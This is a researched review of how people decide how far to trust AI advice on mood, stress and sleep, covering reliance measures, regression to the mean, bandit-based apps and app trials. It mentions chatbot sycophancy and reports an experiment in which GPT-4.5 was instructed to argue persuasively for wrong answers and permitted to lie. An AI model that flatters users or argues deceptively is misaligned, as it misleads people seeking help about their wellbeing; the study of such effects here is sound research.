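# Trust in AI Advice on Mental Wellbeing: How Users Decide How Far to Rely on It

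## What trust, reliance and calibration mean for wellbeing advice

People use chatbots, phone apps and wearable devices for help with everyday problems with mood, stress, sleep and relationships, and many act on the advice. Estimates of the share who use general chatbots for mental health range from roughly a quarter to a half, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*. A wellbeing tool is any app, chatbot or AI coach that someone uses for such help, including a general chatbot not built for it.

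A user tells an AI assistant one evening that the day went badly. The assistant replies with some sympathy and suggests a twenty-minute walk and a message to a friend. The user has to decide whether to follow the suggestions, but nothing on the screen shows whether they are good advice for this person tonight. The user can go by how the reply reads, how earlier suggestions turned out, and what they already believe about walks and friends. Researchers who study such decisions took most of their terms from work on autopilots and factory control rooms, and those terms fit wellbeing advice less well.

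### How the tools arrive at a suggestion

Chatbots can produce the same suggestion in very different ways. The oldest kind follows a script. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, picked a keyword from the user's sentence and turned it into a question. If a user mentioned their mother, it asked to hear more about her. Later scripted apps such as Woebot, Wysa and Tess were more complex. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* explains that chatbots of this type use decision trees and if–then rules to select replies that designers wrote in advance. In the mental-health versions, a structured treatment framework often limits what the program can output, according to *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, which also notes that these chatbots are stiff and poor at understanding what users mean. If such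 an app recommends a walk, a person decided in advance that it should do so at that point. Scripted tools are becoming less common. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* recounts that Woebot's app closed in 2025 and that Wysa now mixes its rules with generated text.

An exercise recommender ranks a fixed library of exercises (breathing exercises, gratitude lists, short walks) for each user. The ranking may draw on a questionnaire, the time of day, or how this user and similar users rated earlier exercises. The library sets a minimum quality for the advice, but the ranking is only as good as the ratings.

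Wearable coaches start from measurements. Google describes a coach that looks for trends in the user's data, asks follow-up questions and then makes recommendations. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* gives "Do I get better sleep after exercising?" as an example of a question such a coach should be able to handle. To answer it, the coach has to compare nights after exercise with other nights. The attraction is that the answer is specific to the user, but the days when a person exercises may also differ from their other days in ways besides exercise.

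A general chatbot runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue a conversation plausibly. No one wrote the advice about the walk, and it isn't based on a treatment plan unless somebody put one into the model's instructions. *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) points out that the training favours high-probability phrasing, which is safe and a little formulaic, and that wrong answers can sound as assured as correct ones. Suggesting a walk and a message to a friend is about as high-probability as advice gets, though it may still be excellent advice.

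### Terms from the study of automation

In 1997 the automation researchers Parasuraman and Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse meant overreliance, where an operator leaves the work to a machine without monitoring it. Disuse meant neglecting a system that could have helped, which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse meant that designers and managers automated a job without regard for the people left doing the rest of it.

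Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, tied misuse and disuse to trust, using cases from heavy industry and transport. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See treated trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

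For chatbots Jaidka and Cai use a narrower definition that is easier to apply, and it suits wellbeing tools in general. Trust is a user's willingness to accept a tool's suggestions, and act on them, without checking. The other terms follow from keeping this attitude apart from the facts about the tool and from the user's behaviour:

- **Trustworthiness** is how good the tool's suggestions in fact are, for this user and this problem.
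- **Reliance** is acting on a suggestion. The user goes for the walk.
- **Overreliance** is following advice that is wrong, or worse than what the user would otherwise have done.
- **Underreliance** is rejecting advice that would have helped.
- **Calibration** is the match between a user's trust or reliance and the tool's trustworthiness.

Lee and See drew calibration as a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. A single point on this graph can hide differences between the subjects a system advises on. Suppose an app's suggestions about sleep help a user seven times in ten, and its suggestions about relationships three times in ten. If the user expects both to help five times in ten, their trust is right on average, but they trust the sleep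 advice too little and the relationship advice too much. In Lee and See's terms, this trust lacks functional specificity, because it attaches to the app as a whole. General chatbots encourage this mistake because they cover every subject in the same window and the same fluent tone.

Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust in a system: performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). They argue that trust resting on only one of these tends to be fragile. A pilot can learn something about all three from training. The user of a wellbeing chatbot can hardly inspect the process, and has to guess how far its purpose is to help and how far to bring customers back. That leaves performance, which the user judges by their own impression of whether past suggestions worked.

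### Why trust and reliance come apart

Reliance is not a direct measure of trust, though researchers can count actions more easily than they can measure attitudes. Lee and See explain why, using a psychological model they adopt in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The user with the bad day may trust the suggestion completely but stay home because it is raining.

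Users can also rely on a system without trusting it much. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists motives for reliance that have little to do with trust, including saving time and exploring what the system can do. Users may also follow advice because they have little to lose. A walk takes twenty minutes, so a user who thinks the advice is probably nonsense can still reasonably try it. Trust scarcely enters into such a case by Lee and See's definition, because so little is at stake. It matters more when a user is deciding whether to message a friend after a falling-out, because they have more to lose.

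Jaidka and Cai cite a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries that shows the same gap. Two thirds of respondents used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. Jaidka and Cai think heavy use reflects convenience more than confidence. People may also be warier when asked about "AI" in general than when using the particular tool on their phone.

Trust ratings are also a poor guide to whether people rely on a system at the right moments. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe that a person may report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. This is a particular worry with wellbeing tools because chatbots tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users more than the facts support.

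### How experimenters measure reliance

Most laboratory work uses a procedure that psychologists first developed for advice between people. A participant answers a question, sees some advice, and answers again. Where the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had participants guess a person's weight from a photograph and then showed everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. Someone who first guessed 143 and then moved to 153 has moved 10 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. The same measure works for a few kinds of wellbeing advice. If a user plans to go to bed at midnight, an app recommends 10.30 and the user goes to bed at 11.30, the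 user has moved 30 of the 90 minutes, a weight of 0.33.

A weight of 0.33 is close to normal. Logg and colleagues report that people usually move 30 to 35% of the way towards another person's advice, although moving halfway would generally make them more accurate when the adviser is one person picked at random. But that benefit depends on the adviser being about as good as the person advised. The weight measures how far the user moved, so it isn't enough to judge whether they should have moved at all.

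To judge that, experimenters need to know whether the advice was right. Suppose a participant answers 20 questions with two options each, and the advice is right on 12 of them and wrong on 8. The results might look like this:

| | Participant follows the advice | Participant does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (12) | 9: appropriate reliance | 3: underreliance |
| Advice is wrong (8) | 6: overreliance | 2: appropriate self-reliance |

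This participant agreed with the advice 15 times out of 20. They followed three quarters of the right advice and three quarters of the wrong advice, so they did not tell the two apart at all, though a 75% agreement rate may look like moderate, sensible trust. With 11 correct final answers, they did slightly worse than if they had accepted all the advice.

Agreement also overstates the influence of the advice, since the participant may have held the same view already. Suppose that on the 12 questions with right advice, the participant's first answer was already right 7 times, and they switched to the advice on 2of the other 5. On the 8 with wrong advice, their first answer was wrong 4 times, and they gave up a right answer on 2 of the other 4. Only 4 of the 15 agreements then involve a change of mind. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for this finer count. *Relative AI reliance*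 is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches, here 2 of 5, or 0.4. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps their answer, here 2 of 4, or 0.5. A participant who always told right advice from wrong would score 1 on both. These figures require a first answer, which is why 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review had people answer before they saw any advice, something hardly anyone does at home before opening an app.

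Earlier experiments with such methods found both aversion to algorithms and a preference for them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even though 83% of the participants who saw both forecasters at work had seen the model do better. Logg and colleagues found "algorithm appreciation", with people giving identical advice a weight of 0.45 when it was credited to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was credited to other people. The two results are partly compatible, because Dietvorst's participants tended to prefer the model until they saw it err. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, found a modest preference for AI (0.27 standard deviations) where people thought it more capable than humans and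 saw no need for advice fitted to the individual. Elsewhere they preferred humans, by 0.50. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), an account of the same work, includes therapy among the cases where people prefer humans, because they want someone to recognise their particular circumstances. Attitudes have been changing, though. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of two decades of consumer experiments, puts the average aversion at 0.21 standard deviations and finds it close to zero in the most recent years. Neither aversion nor appreciation can therefore be safely assumed when predicting what someone will do with a chatbot's advice today.

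### Where the measures strain

The photograph task had a known correct answer, and Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after every practice forecast. The user with the bad day can check some of what a wellbeing tool says, such as how long caffeine stays in the body, but not whether to message this friend tonight. Without a right answer, no one can fill in the rows of the table. Ibrahim and colleagues make this point about relationship advice and emotional support generally. They add that conversational advice rarely arrives as one item to accept or refuse. A user who takes the walk but doesn't send the message has followed half of the advice, though perhaps the more important half.

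Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, take the objection further. They argue that calibration assumes a known correct answer, a stable standard to judge by, and a decision whose goals and options are already settled. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming, and an AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. That path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The recommendation was correct, and trust in it was well placed by the usual definition, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about. Similarly, a walk may be a good remedy for a bad day when the user really needs to decide whether to leave the job that keeps causing bad days. The standard can also shift during the conversation, because talking to the assistant may change what the user wants.

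Calibration is still useful for wellbeing, because a tool can be better or worse at helping people sleep, and a user can expect too much of it. But users' own sense of being well calibrated is weak evidence that they are. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who trusted their chosen system more also tended to think their trust was better calibrated. As Rehman points out, only independent evidence of how the systems perform could show whether these users were right, and the survey had none.

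Even good evidence that advice works for other people may not apply to a particular user. Suppose an evening walk improves the mood of six people in ten, makes no difference to three, and leaves one with a sore knee and a worse mood. "Helps six in ten" describes the advice accurately but is a poor guide for the tenth person. In a quiz, the right answer is the same for everybody, so an adviser's score with other people helps predict whether its next answer will be right. A wellbeing tool's trustworthiness, however, depends on who is asking, and personalisation can improve it only if the tool can find out which users are alike.

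The hardest problem is establishing the counterfactual, which is how the same user would have felt that evening without the advice. Suppose ten users take the walk and seven report feeling better. The walk helped all seven if none of them would have recovered without it, but only two if the other five would have recovered anyway. One of the three who felt no better might even have recovered by staying home. The ten reports would be the same in every case, and no user can tell from their own experience whether the walk changed how they felt.

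Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by outcomes when there is no correct output to compare the advice with. They would check whether the user reached their goal and whether their wellbeing held up, if necessary days or weeks later. They define appropriate reliance as relying on the tool and getting the desired outcome, overreliance as relying on it without getting that outcome, and underreliance as not relying on it and missing an outcome that only relying on it would have brought. This at least allows researchers to study the advice that people ask for. But the five users who would have recovered over dinner now count as cases of appropriate reliance, and someone who took sound advice on an evening when nothing could have helped counts as overreliant. The definitions of appropriate reliance and overreliance also need to account for what would have happened otherwise, which only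 the definition of underreliance does.

Benk and Sokol would rather judge the process, meaning whether the person framed the problem well and chose a sensible way of deciding. They concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success. For wellbeing advice, the right standard seems to be a comparison with what the user would otherwise have done. Nobody can observe that for a single person, but researchers can estimate the difference for groups by randomly assigning who receives the advice.

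## What the question "do you feel better?" can and cannot show

Suppose the assistant that recommended the walk asks an hour later, "Do you feel better?" The reply is outcome feedback, or information about what happened after the advice. On its own, it can't show whether the walk helped, since the user might have recovered anyway. Many wellbeing tools still collect this feedback, often as mood ratings before and after an exercise. Researchers in a UK trial asked a similar question of people who had taken AI advice.

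The user can use the reply to judge how far to trust the next suggestion, and the tool can use it to choose what to suggest next. The user's problem is harder because they need to know whether the suggestions are better than going without them, whereas the tool can improve just by comparing its suggestions with each other.

### What ten evenings can teach the user

Suppose that when the user feels low in the evening, their mood lifts within an hour on 60% of occasions without any help. The walk either works, raising this to 70%, or has no effect. The user initially thinks these are equally likely, then tries the walk on ten low evenings and feels better on seven.

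Seven in ten is just what a working suggestion should produce, but it is also close to what would have happened anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how little the user has learned. Each evening with a lift multiplies the odds that the walk works by 70/60, and each evening without one multiplies them by 30/40:

(70/60)⁷ × (30/40)³ ≈ 1.24

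Odds of 1.24 to 1 are a probability of about 55%. Ten evenings of walking have moved the user from 50% to 55%.

Now suppose the user wrongly thinks that their mood would lift on only 20% of such evenings without help. Each lift then multiplies the odds by 70/20 and each failure by 30/80. The same ten evenings give odds of about 340 to 1, so the user is more than 99% sure that the walk works. Other results show the same gap:

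| Evenings with a lift, out of 10 | Belief that the walk works, if the user knows the unaided rate is 60% | Belief if the user assumes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 80% |
| 7 | 55% | over 99% |
| 10 | 82% | over 99% |

A user whose mood lifts five times in ten has done slightly worse than they would expect to without the walk, yet the mistaken user is 80% sure that it works. The mistake is easy to make because no app records how the user feels on evenings when they don't open it. Even if their mood lifts all ten times, a well-informed user should still have some doubt that the walk works.

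To find out whether the walk helps, the user would have to compare low evenings with and without it. Statisticians usually plan such comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. By that standard, detecting a rise from 60% to 70% requires roughly 350 low evenings with the walk and 350 without. Someone with one low evening a week would need more than thirteen years. If the walk raised the rate to 90%, about 30 evenings of each kind would be enough. So a user can reasonably learn from experience that a suggestion helps a lot, or that it reliably makes things worse, but not that it helps a little, and many wellbeing suggestions probably help a little at most.

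Even data from 700 evenings would not separate the effect of the walk from a placebo effect, an improvement that comes from expecting the walk to help. Designers can ask better questions than "do you feel better?", but better wording can't replace a comparison with evenings when the user didn't walk.

### Why the worst moods improve anyway

The unaided rate of recovery is also likely to be highest when people turn to the app. Someone's mood on a given evening depends partly on how they generally feel and partly on passing things, such as a bad meeting or a poor night's sleep. An unusually low reading tends to come from an evening when several of these went wrong together, and they are unlikely to all go wrong again by the next reading. The next reading therefore tends to be closer to the person's usual mood, whatever they do in between, an effect known as regression to the mean.

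The size of the effect depends on the correlation between the two readings, which is 1 if the second follows exactly from the first and 0 if the two are unrelated. If both readings use the same scale and have the same spread, the second one's expected distance from the average is the first one's distance multiplied by the correlation. Say a user's mood averages 6 out of 10, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 1.5 points. On a terrible evening it is 3, which is 2 standard deviations below average. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected next reading is 1 standard deviation below average, or 4.5. The user's mood will rise by 1.5 points on average without any help, and if they have followed a worthless suggestion in the meantime, it will seem to have worked.

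If the same user had opened the app on an ordinary evening, with a mood rating of 6, the expected rise would be zero. A tool that people use only on their worst evenings will therefore seem to help more than an equally good tool that they use every day. The expected rise also depends on when the app asks, because readings taken close together are usually more alike. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two readings, the expected rise from 3 is only 0.6 points. If the app waits longer before asking, its suggestion has more time to work, but the user's mood also has more time to recover by itself.

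### How a tool learns what to suggest

Many tools that adapt to their users rely on a bandit algorithm, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of slot machines wants to find the one that pays best without wasting too many coins on the others. In a wellbeing app, each exercise corresponds to a machine, and the user's response corresponds to the payout, which programmers call the reward.

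Thompson sampling is a common way of choosing. Take an app with two exercises, a walk and a breathing exercise, which counts each attempt as a success or a failure:

1. The app keeps a tally for each exercise. So far the walk has 8 successes and 2 failures, and the breathing exercise has 1 of each.
2. From each tally the algorithm works out a range of plausible success rates. The walk's range is fairly narrow and centres on about 75%. The range for the breathing exercise centres on 50% and is very wide, because two attempts are little to go on.
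3. The algorithm draws one rate at random from each range and suggests the exercise with the higher draw.
4. It adds the result to the tally, and the next round starts from the new ranges.

If the algorithm began with no information about either exercise, the breathing exercise will win the draw about 18% of the time. The app mostly suggests what has worked, but it still sometimes suggests the exercise it has little evidence about. If the breathing exercise then does well, its range shifts upwards and the app suggests it more often. If it does badly, the app gradually stops suggesting it.

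These steps are the same whatever the reward represents. The algorithm shifts towards whichever exercise earns the highest reward, so an app that rewards the wrong outcome will get steadily better at producing it.

*Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (Sahu, Sneh and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week study of a phone app called LogMe with 70 students at an Indian university. Every hour from morning to evening, the app asked students what they were doing and whom they were with, then suggested a small task such as neck rolls, listening to music or writing down a worry. A separate Thompson sampler chose the tasks for each of ten activities, starting with data from a survey of 19 other students about which tasks were feasible when. Most of those surveyed thought they could do neck rolls during a lecture, but hardly any thought they could go for a walk.

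LogMe then asked, "Will you perform the given task at this moment?" The reward was 1 for "yes", 0.5 for "yes, but not feasible right now" and 0 for "no". The researchers told the students that they didn't have to do the task, and the app recorded neither whether they did it nor how they felt afterwards. The reward is therefore nearer to trust than to reliance, since it measures willingness to act on a suggestion. It doesn't measure whether the suggestion helped. LogMe would learn to suggest funny videos if students happily agreed to watch them, even if the videos did nothing for them.

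This reward suited the study's purpose of finding out when students are open to suggestions, but it can't show much else. The average reward was highest in the evening. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the students' mood may have been lower then, but they had no mood ratings to check this. They also report that the average reward stayed above a baseline of 0.5. That baseline is the score a student would get by always answering "yes, but not feasible right now", not the result of another method tested on other students.

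### Rewarding the change in how people feel

*Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (Ben Yehuda, Gilad-Bachrach and Udi, 2024) used a reward much closer to "do you feel better?". A chatbot sent one-minute exercises over WhatsApp to 29 parents of young children. Parents rated their stress from 1 to 7 before each exercise and ten minutes after it, and the algorithm used the fall in stress as its reward. It also took into account how recently it had offered each kind of exercise, since people tire of repeats.

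The study's most useful feature was a small control group. For the first two weeks, seven parents rated their stress twice with no exercise in between, while 21 received exercises that the chatbot picked at random. Stress fell by 0.38 points on average with an exercise and rose by 0.14 without one. In a statistical model that accounted for repeated ratings by the same people, the difference was 0.32 points (p = 0.001). The benefit was small, but the exercises took only a minute.

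The control parents' stress did not fall by itself, even though regression to the mean would normally lower it. This is probably because the chatbot set the timing. Parents could start an exercise themselves, but none did, so the first ratings did not come from moments that parents had picked for being unusually bad. If people opened an app in distress, they would show a much larger improvement unrelated to the app, which would have to be subtracted from the total to find the app's effect.

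The comparison is weaker, though, because parents in the control group took up about 77% of the chatbot's approaches, while those receiving random exercises took up about 49%. The ratings around an exercise therefore come more selectively from moments when a parent had time and felt like doing one, and stress may have been easing at those moments anyway.

In the last two weeks, the personalised algorithm began choosing exercises for 16 parents, while 10 received random ones. Among parents who had started on random exercises, stress fell by an average of 0.57 points with personalised exercises and 0.42 with random ones. Ben Yehuda and colleagues conclude that their algorithm is superior, mainly because its results were more consistent from week to week. But they found no significant difference between the personalised exercises and the random ones of the first two weeks. With so few parents,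 the study is fair evidence that doing an exercise is better than doing none, but weak evidence that choosing it by algorithm adds any benefit.

A tool can also take its reward from a sensor. *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (Wang, Griffith and colleagues, 2025) describes HealthGuru, a sleep chatbot that recommends activities such as yoga, reading or a gym session. Its reward is the sleep score from a ring that the user wears. A bandit algorithm estimates the score to expect from each activity given the time, temperature and weather, adds a bonus for activities whose estimates are still uncertain, and picks the activity with the highest total. Over eight weeks, 16 people used both HealthGuru and a simpler chatbot, and they slept longer with HealthGuru. A sleep score does not depend on the user's wish to be polite or to feel that the effort was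 worthwhile. But many things besides the recommended activity affect a night's sleep, and someone can score well and still wake up miserable.

With either kind of reward, a bandit has one advantage over a user judging the same suggestions. If it tries every exercise in similar circumstances, unaided recovery inflates all of their scores by about the same amount, so the ranking can still be right. But if an app offers the breathing exercise mostly on terrible evenings and the gratitude list on ordinary ones, regression to the mean will inflate the breathing exercise's score more.

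A correct ranking of exercises still doesn't show that the best one is better than doing nothing. The app can test this only if it sometimes makes no suggestion and still asks for a rating, as the WhatsApp chatbot did with its control group. An app with thousands of users could collect 350 occasions of each kind in a day, while a single user would need years. But the result would apply to the average user and wouldn't identify someone whose knee gets sore from walking.

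### Why app records flatter the app

Companies that run wellbeing apps hold far more ratings than any of these experiments produced, and the ratings usually improve over time. This improvement is hard to interpret because users decide for themselves whether to keep using the app, how much to use it and whether to give a rating.

Happify, an app that offers short activities based on gratitude, mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy, asks its users about their wellbeing every two weeks. In *The Effects of a Digital Mental Health Intervention in Adults* (2021), Montgomery, Boucher and colleagues, who worked for the company, studied users with heart disease, diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol. Of the 18,905 who signed up, 4,262 did at least one activity, completed at least two assessments and had done no more than three activities before the first. Of these, 2,107 had a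 later assessment between six weeks and six months after sign-up, and 1,803 remained after exclusions for missing data. The results therefore describe fewer than one in ten of the people who signed up. Users who felt no better had less reason to stay and fill in another questionnaire, so probably few of them are among the 1,803.

Those who remained improved by nearly 9 points in six months on a scale from 0 to 100. They had started at an average of 46, around the lowest quarter of the general population, so regression to the mean would produce some of this improvement. Montgomery and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that users who did at least two activities a week improved faster, by about 14 points compared with 5 for less active users. They argue that time alone would have helped both groups equally.

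That argument is weaker because the two groups differed from the start. In the researchers' model, the more active users were already 7.6 points ahead at the first assessment, when nobody had done more than three activities. People who have more energy, or whose lives are already getting easier, may both do more activities and recover faster. Feeling better may also lead people to do more activities. Montgomery and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say that the faster improvement does not settle the question.

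The records of Paradym, an app that teaches emotional awareness through stories, raise the same problem. Metaxa, Liverpool and colleagues (2025) analysed them in *Improving Mental Health and Well-Being Through the Paradym App*. Of the 3,237 users who had completed at least one of the app's questionnaires, only 787 had completed another. After 74 days on average, depression scores had fallen by 1.26 points on a 27-point scale, which Metaxa and colleagues took as positive preliminary evidence that the app works. But the study had no control group, so it is hard to tell whether users would have improved as much without the app.

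Randomised trials can have the same problem when researchers report only the change within one group. Al-Refae, Al-Refae and colleagues (2021), in *A Self-Compassion and Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Mobile Intervention (Serene)*, randomly assigned people to a meditation app or a waiting list. Their summary compares the two groups on depression, where the app group did better by 0.43 standard deviations. For stress and anxiety, it gives only the fall within the app group, so those results have the same weakness as the Happify and Paradym figures.

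### When 81% say the app helped

A trial with Australian workers shows how much users' impressions can differ from measured effects. For *Selective Prevention of Depression in Workers Using a Smartphone App*, Deady, Collins and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,084 people who were at least moderately stressed but not depressed. They randomly assigned 1,053 participants to use Anchored, an app that offers short daily challenges for 30 days, based on mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy. The other 1,031 received a website with general information about health and stress.

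After a month, 468 of the app users gave feedback. Of these, 81% said the app had at least moderately improved their mental fitness, 91% would recommend it, and 11% had noticed no improvement.

The trial's main measure was how many people became depressed over six months. The estimate was 9.95% in the app group and 9.01% in the website group, a difference well within chance. Average depression scores, where lower is better and the maximum is 27, moved as follows:

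| | Start | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | 8.54 | 7.40 | 7.00 | 6.81 |
| Information website | 8.38 | 7.50 | 6.81 | 7.21 |

When the app users gave their feedback, their average score had fallen by 1.14 points, while the website group's had fallen by 0.88, about three quarters as much. Deady and colleagues describe the improvement over time on most of their measures as regression to the mean, which makes sense because they had selected participants for being stressed. The app had a small advantage in depressive symptoms at one month (0.02 standard deviations) and six months (0.08), but none at three months. By three months, the website group's score had fallen by 1.57 points, more than the fall in Paradym's records. The website group differs from the people in those records, but this shows that a drop of that size can happen without a therapeutic app.

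Most people in both groups probably did feel better, so the 81% may have been right about that. But the app users credited the app without knowing how they would have felt with only the website. The researchers asked the website group the same questions, reworded for the website. Those answers would show how much of the 81% to attribute to the app, but the published article reports only the app users' answers.

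The people who answered also tended to have completed more of the app's challenges. Two thirds of everyone given the app completed fewer than ten, compared with 38% of those who gave feedback. The 379 satisfied respondents are 36% of everyone given the app, and the views of most of the others are unknown because they gave no feedback.

About half of the app group completed three challenges or fewer, so a real benefit for regular users could be diluted in the group average. Among the 140 people who completed more than 20 challenges, an estimated 1.1% were depressed at one month, against 9.0% of the website group. But these people had selected themselves, and people who are becoming depressed may well stop doing daily challenges. Deady and colleagues found no meaningful differences between heavy and light users at the start that would explain the result, but that comparison can't rule out that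 some people stopped because they became depressed during the month. The difference in new depression had also disappeared by three months.

### What changes when a therapist sees the scores

Psychotherapists have used patients' ratings to guide treatment for more than twenty years, and many randomised trials have tested the practice. As *The impact of measurement based care at scale* describes, clinicians collect scores on standard questionnaires throughout treatment, share them with the patient, and adapt the treatment accordingly. In many systems, software also compares each patient's scores with data from earlier patients and flags patients who are not improving as expected.

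This comparison provides part of what the question "do you feel better?" lacks. A patient who has improved a little may still be doing worse than similar patients usually do by the sixth session, and the software can alert the therapist. The earlier patients' scores give the therapist a better guide than an impression. They show how recovery in therapy normally goes, but not what would happen without therapy, because those patients were in treatment too.

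Therapists do need more than their own impressions to judge how clients are doing. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes a study in which therapists rated 550 clients after every session. The therapists knew that about 8% of their clinic's clients got worse, which would mean about 44 of the 550, but they predicted failure for only three. Trained professionals who see a person every week can evidently overestimate how well their help is working, so it would be surprising if app users judged their own progress much better alone.

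Giving therapists the scores helps a little. The largest meta-analysis, *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop out* by de Jong and colleagues (2021), combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients. Feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.20) and slightly reduced dropout. An effect of 0.15 means that a randomly chosen patient whose therapist received feedback would be doing better than a randomly chosen patient whose therapist did not about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if feedback had no effect. A newer meta-analysis of 31 randomised studies, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems in Treatment* by Rognstad and colleagues (2022), also found a significant benefit. *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* reports effects of 0.14 to 0.15 in the latest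 and most comprehensive meta-analyses.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes*, a review of eleven meta-analyses, found overall effects ranging from negligible to medium, and *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders* notes that the underlying studies are often poor.

What happens after the warning seems to matter a good deal. For patients who were not on track, de Jong and colleagues found an effect of 0.17 from feedback. The review of eleven meta-analyses reports effects of 0.35 to 0.49 for such patients when therapists also had clinical support tools, which help them work out what is going wrong and what to try instead. A summary of 47 qualitative studies also supports this. The Center for Psychotherapy Research's *How measuring progress during therapy changes the work of therapists*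 (2025) concludes that the benefits depend on how carefully therapists work the measurements into their sessions.

Most wellbeing apps show users their scores with no one to help interpret them. Grow It!, a Dutch app for people aged 12 to 25, collects mood reports through the day and sets small challenges. Its makers added a mood profile that lets users see patterns such as how they tend to feel when they are with friends. Dietvorst, Hillegers and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time personalized feedback in mHealth for adolescents*, compared 386 users who had the profile with 1,269 earlier users who did not. Both groups did 41% of the challenges and rated the app 7.2 out of 10. The groups were not randomised and differed in age, but adjusting for age did not change the result. The study did not compare the groups' gains in wellbeing, so it does not show whether the profile helped anyone feel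 better.

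## Laboratory experiments in which the advice can be marked right or wrong

A user who takes a walk on an AI's advice never finds out whether it was the right advice. In a laboratory, experimenters can ask questions that have right answers and choose whether to reveal those answers. They can then test whether people learn how far to trust an adviser when its mistakes are visible, and whether people learn anything when the mistakes are hidden.

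### Five conversations with an assistant

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that test this question directly. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. In one question, a person in a canoe floating in a swimming pool moves a rock from the canoe into the water, and participants had to say whether the water level goes up or down. It goes down, because the rock pushes aside its own weight of water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks. Only 19% of people got this question right in a pretest. Across all 30 questions, participants in the first experiment scored 49%, no better than guessing.

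They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to lie. For the first four questions, the assigned answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. These were questions on which the participant had felt sure, and the assistant agreed with them on two and disagreed on two. On the fifth question it always disagreed. The main measure was how often participants switched to its answer on that last question:

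| Experiment | Participant's view of the fifth question | Correct answers shown after each conversation? | Assistant right on the first four | Right on two of four | Wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (GPT-5) | Sure, right half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

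The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, and they relied on the assistant less if it had misled them. The 128 students in the second experiment did not see the correct answers, and the assistant's record made no difference to how much they relied on it. Those with the worst assistant still followed it 89% of the time, just after it had argued for four wrong answers in a row, two of which contradicted something they were nearly certain of.

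In both experiments, though, the fifth question was one the student had felt very unsure about, with an average confidence of just over 20%. Someone that unsure might change their answer just by thinking again. Jones and colleagues put the chance of this at about 40%, which makes the 61% less impressive.

The third experiment, a harder test, randomly assigned 420 students to see the answers or not. The fifth question was the one each student was most confidently right about. Their average confidence was 95%, so hardly anyone would have switched by chance. With feedback, 67% followed the assistant that had been right and 21% followed the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

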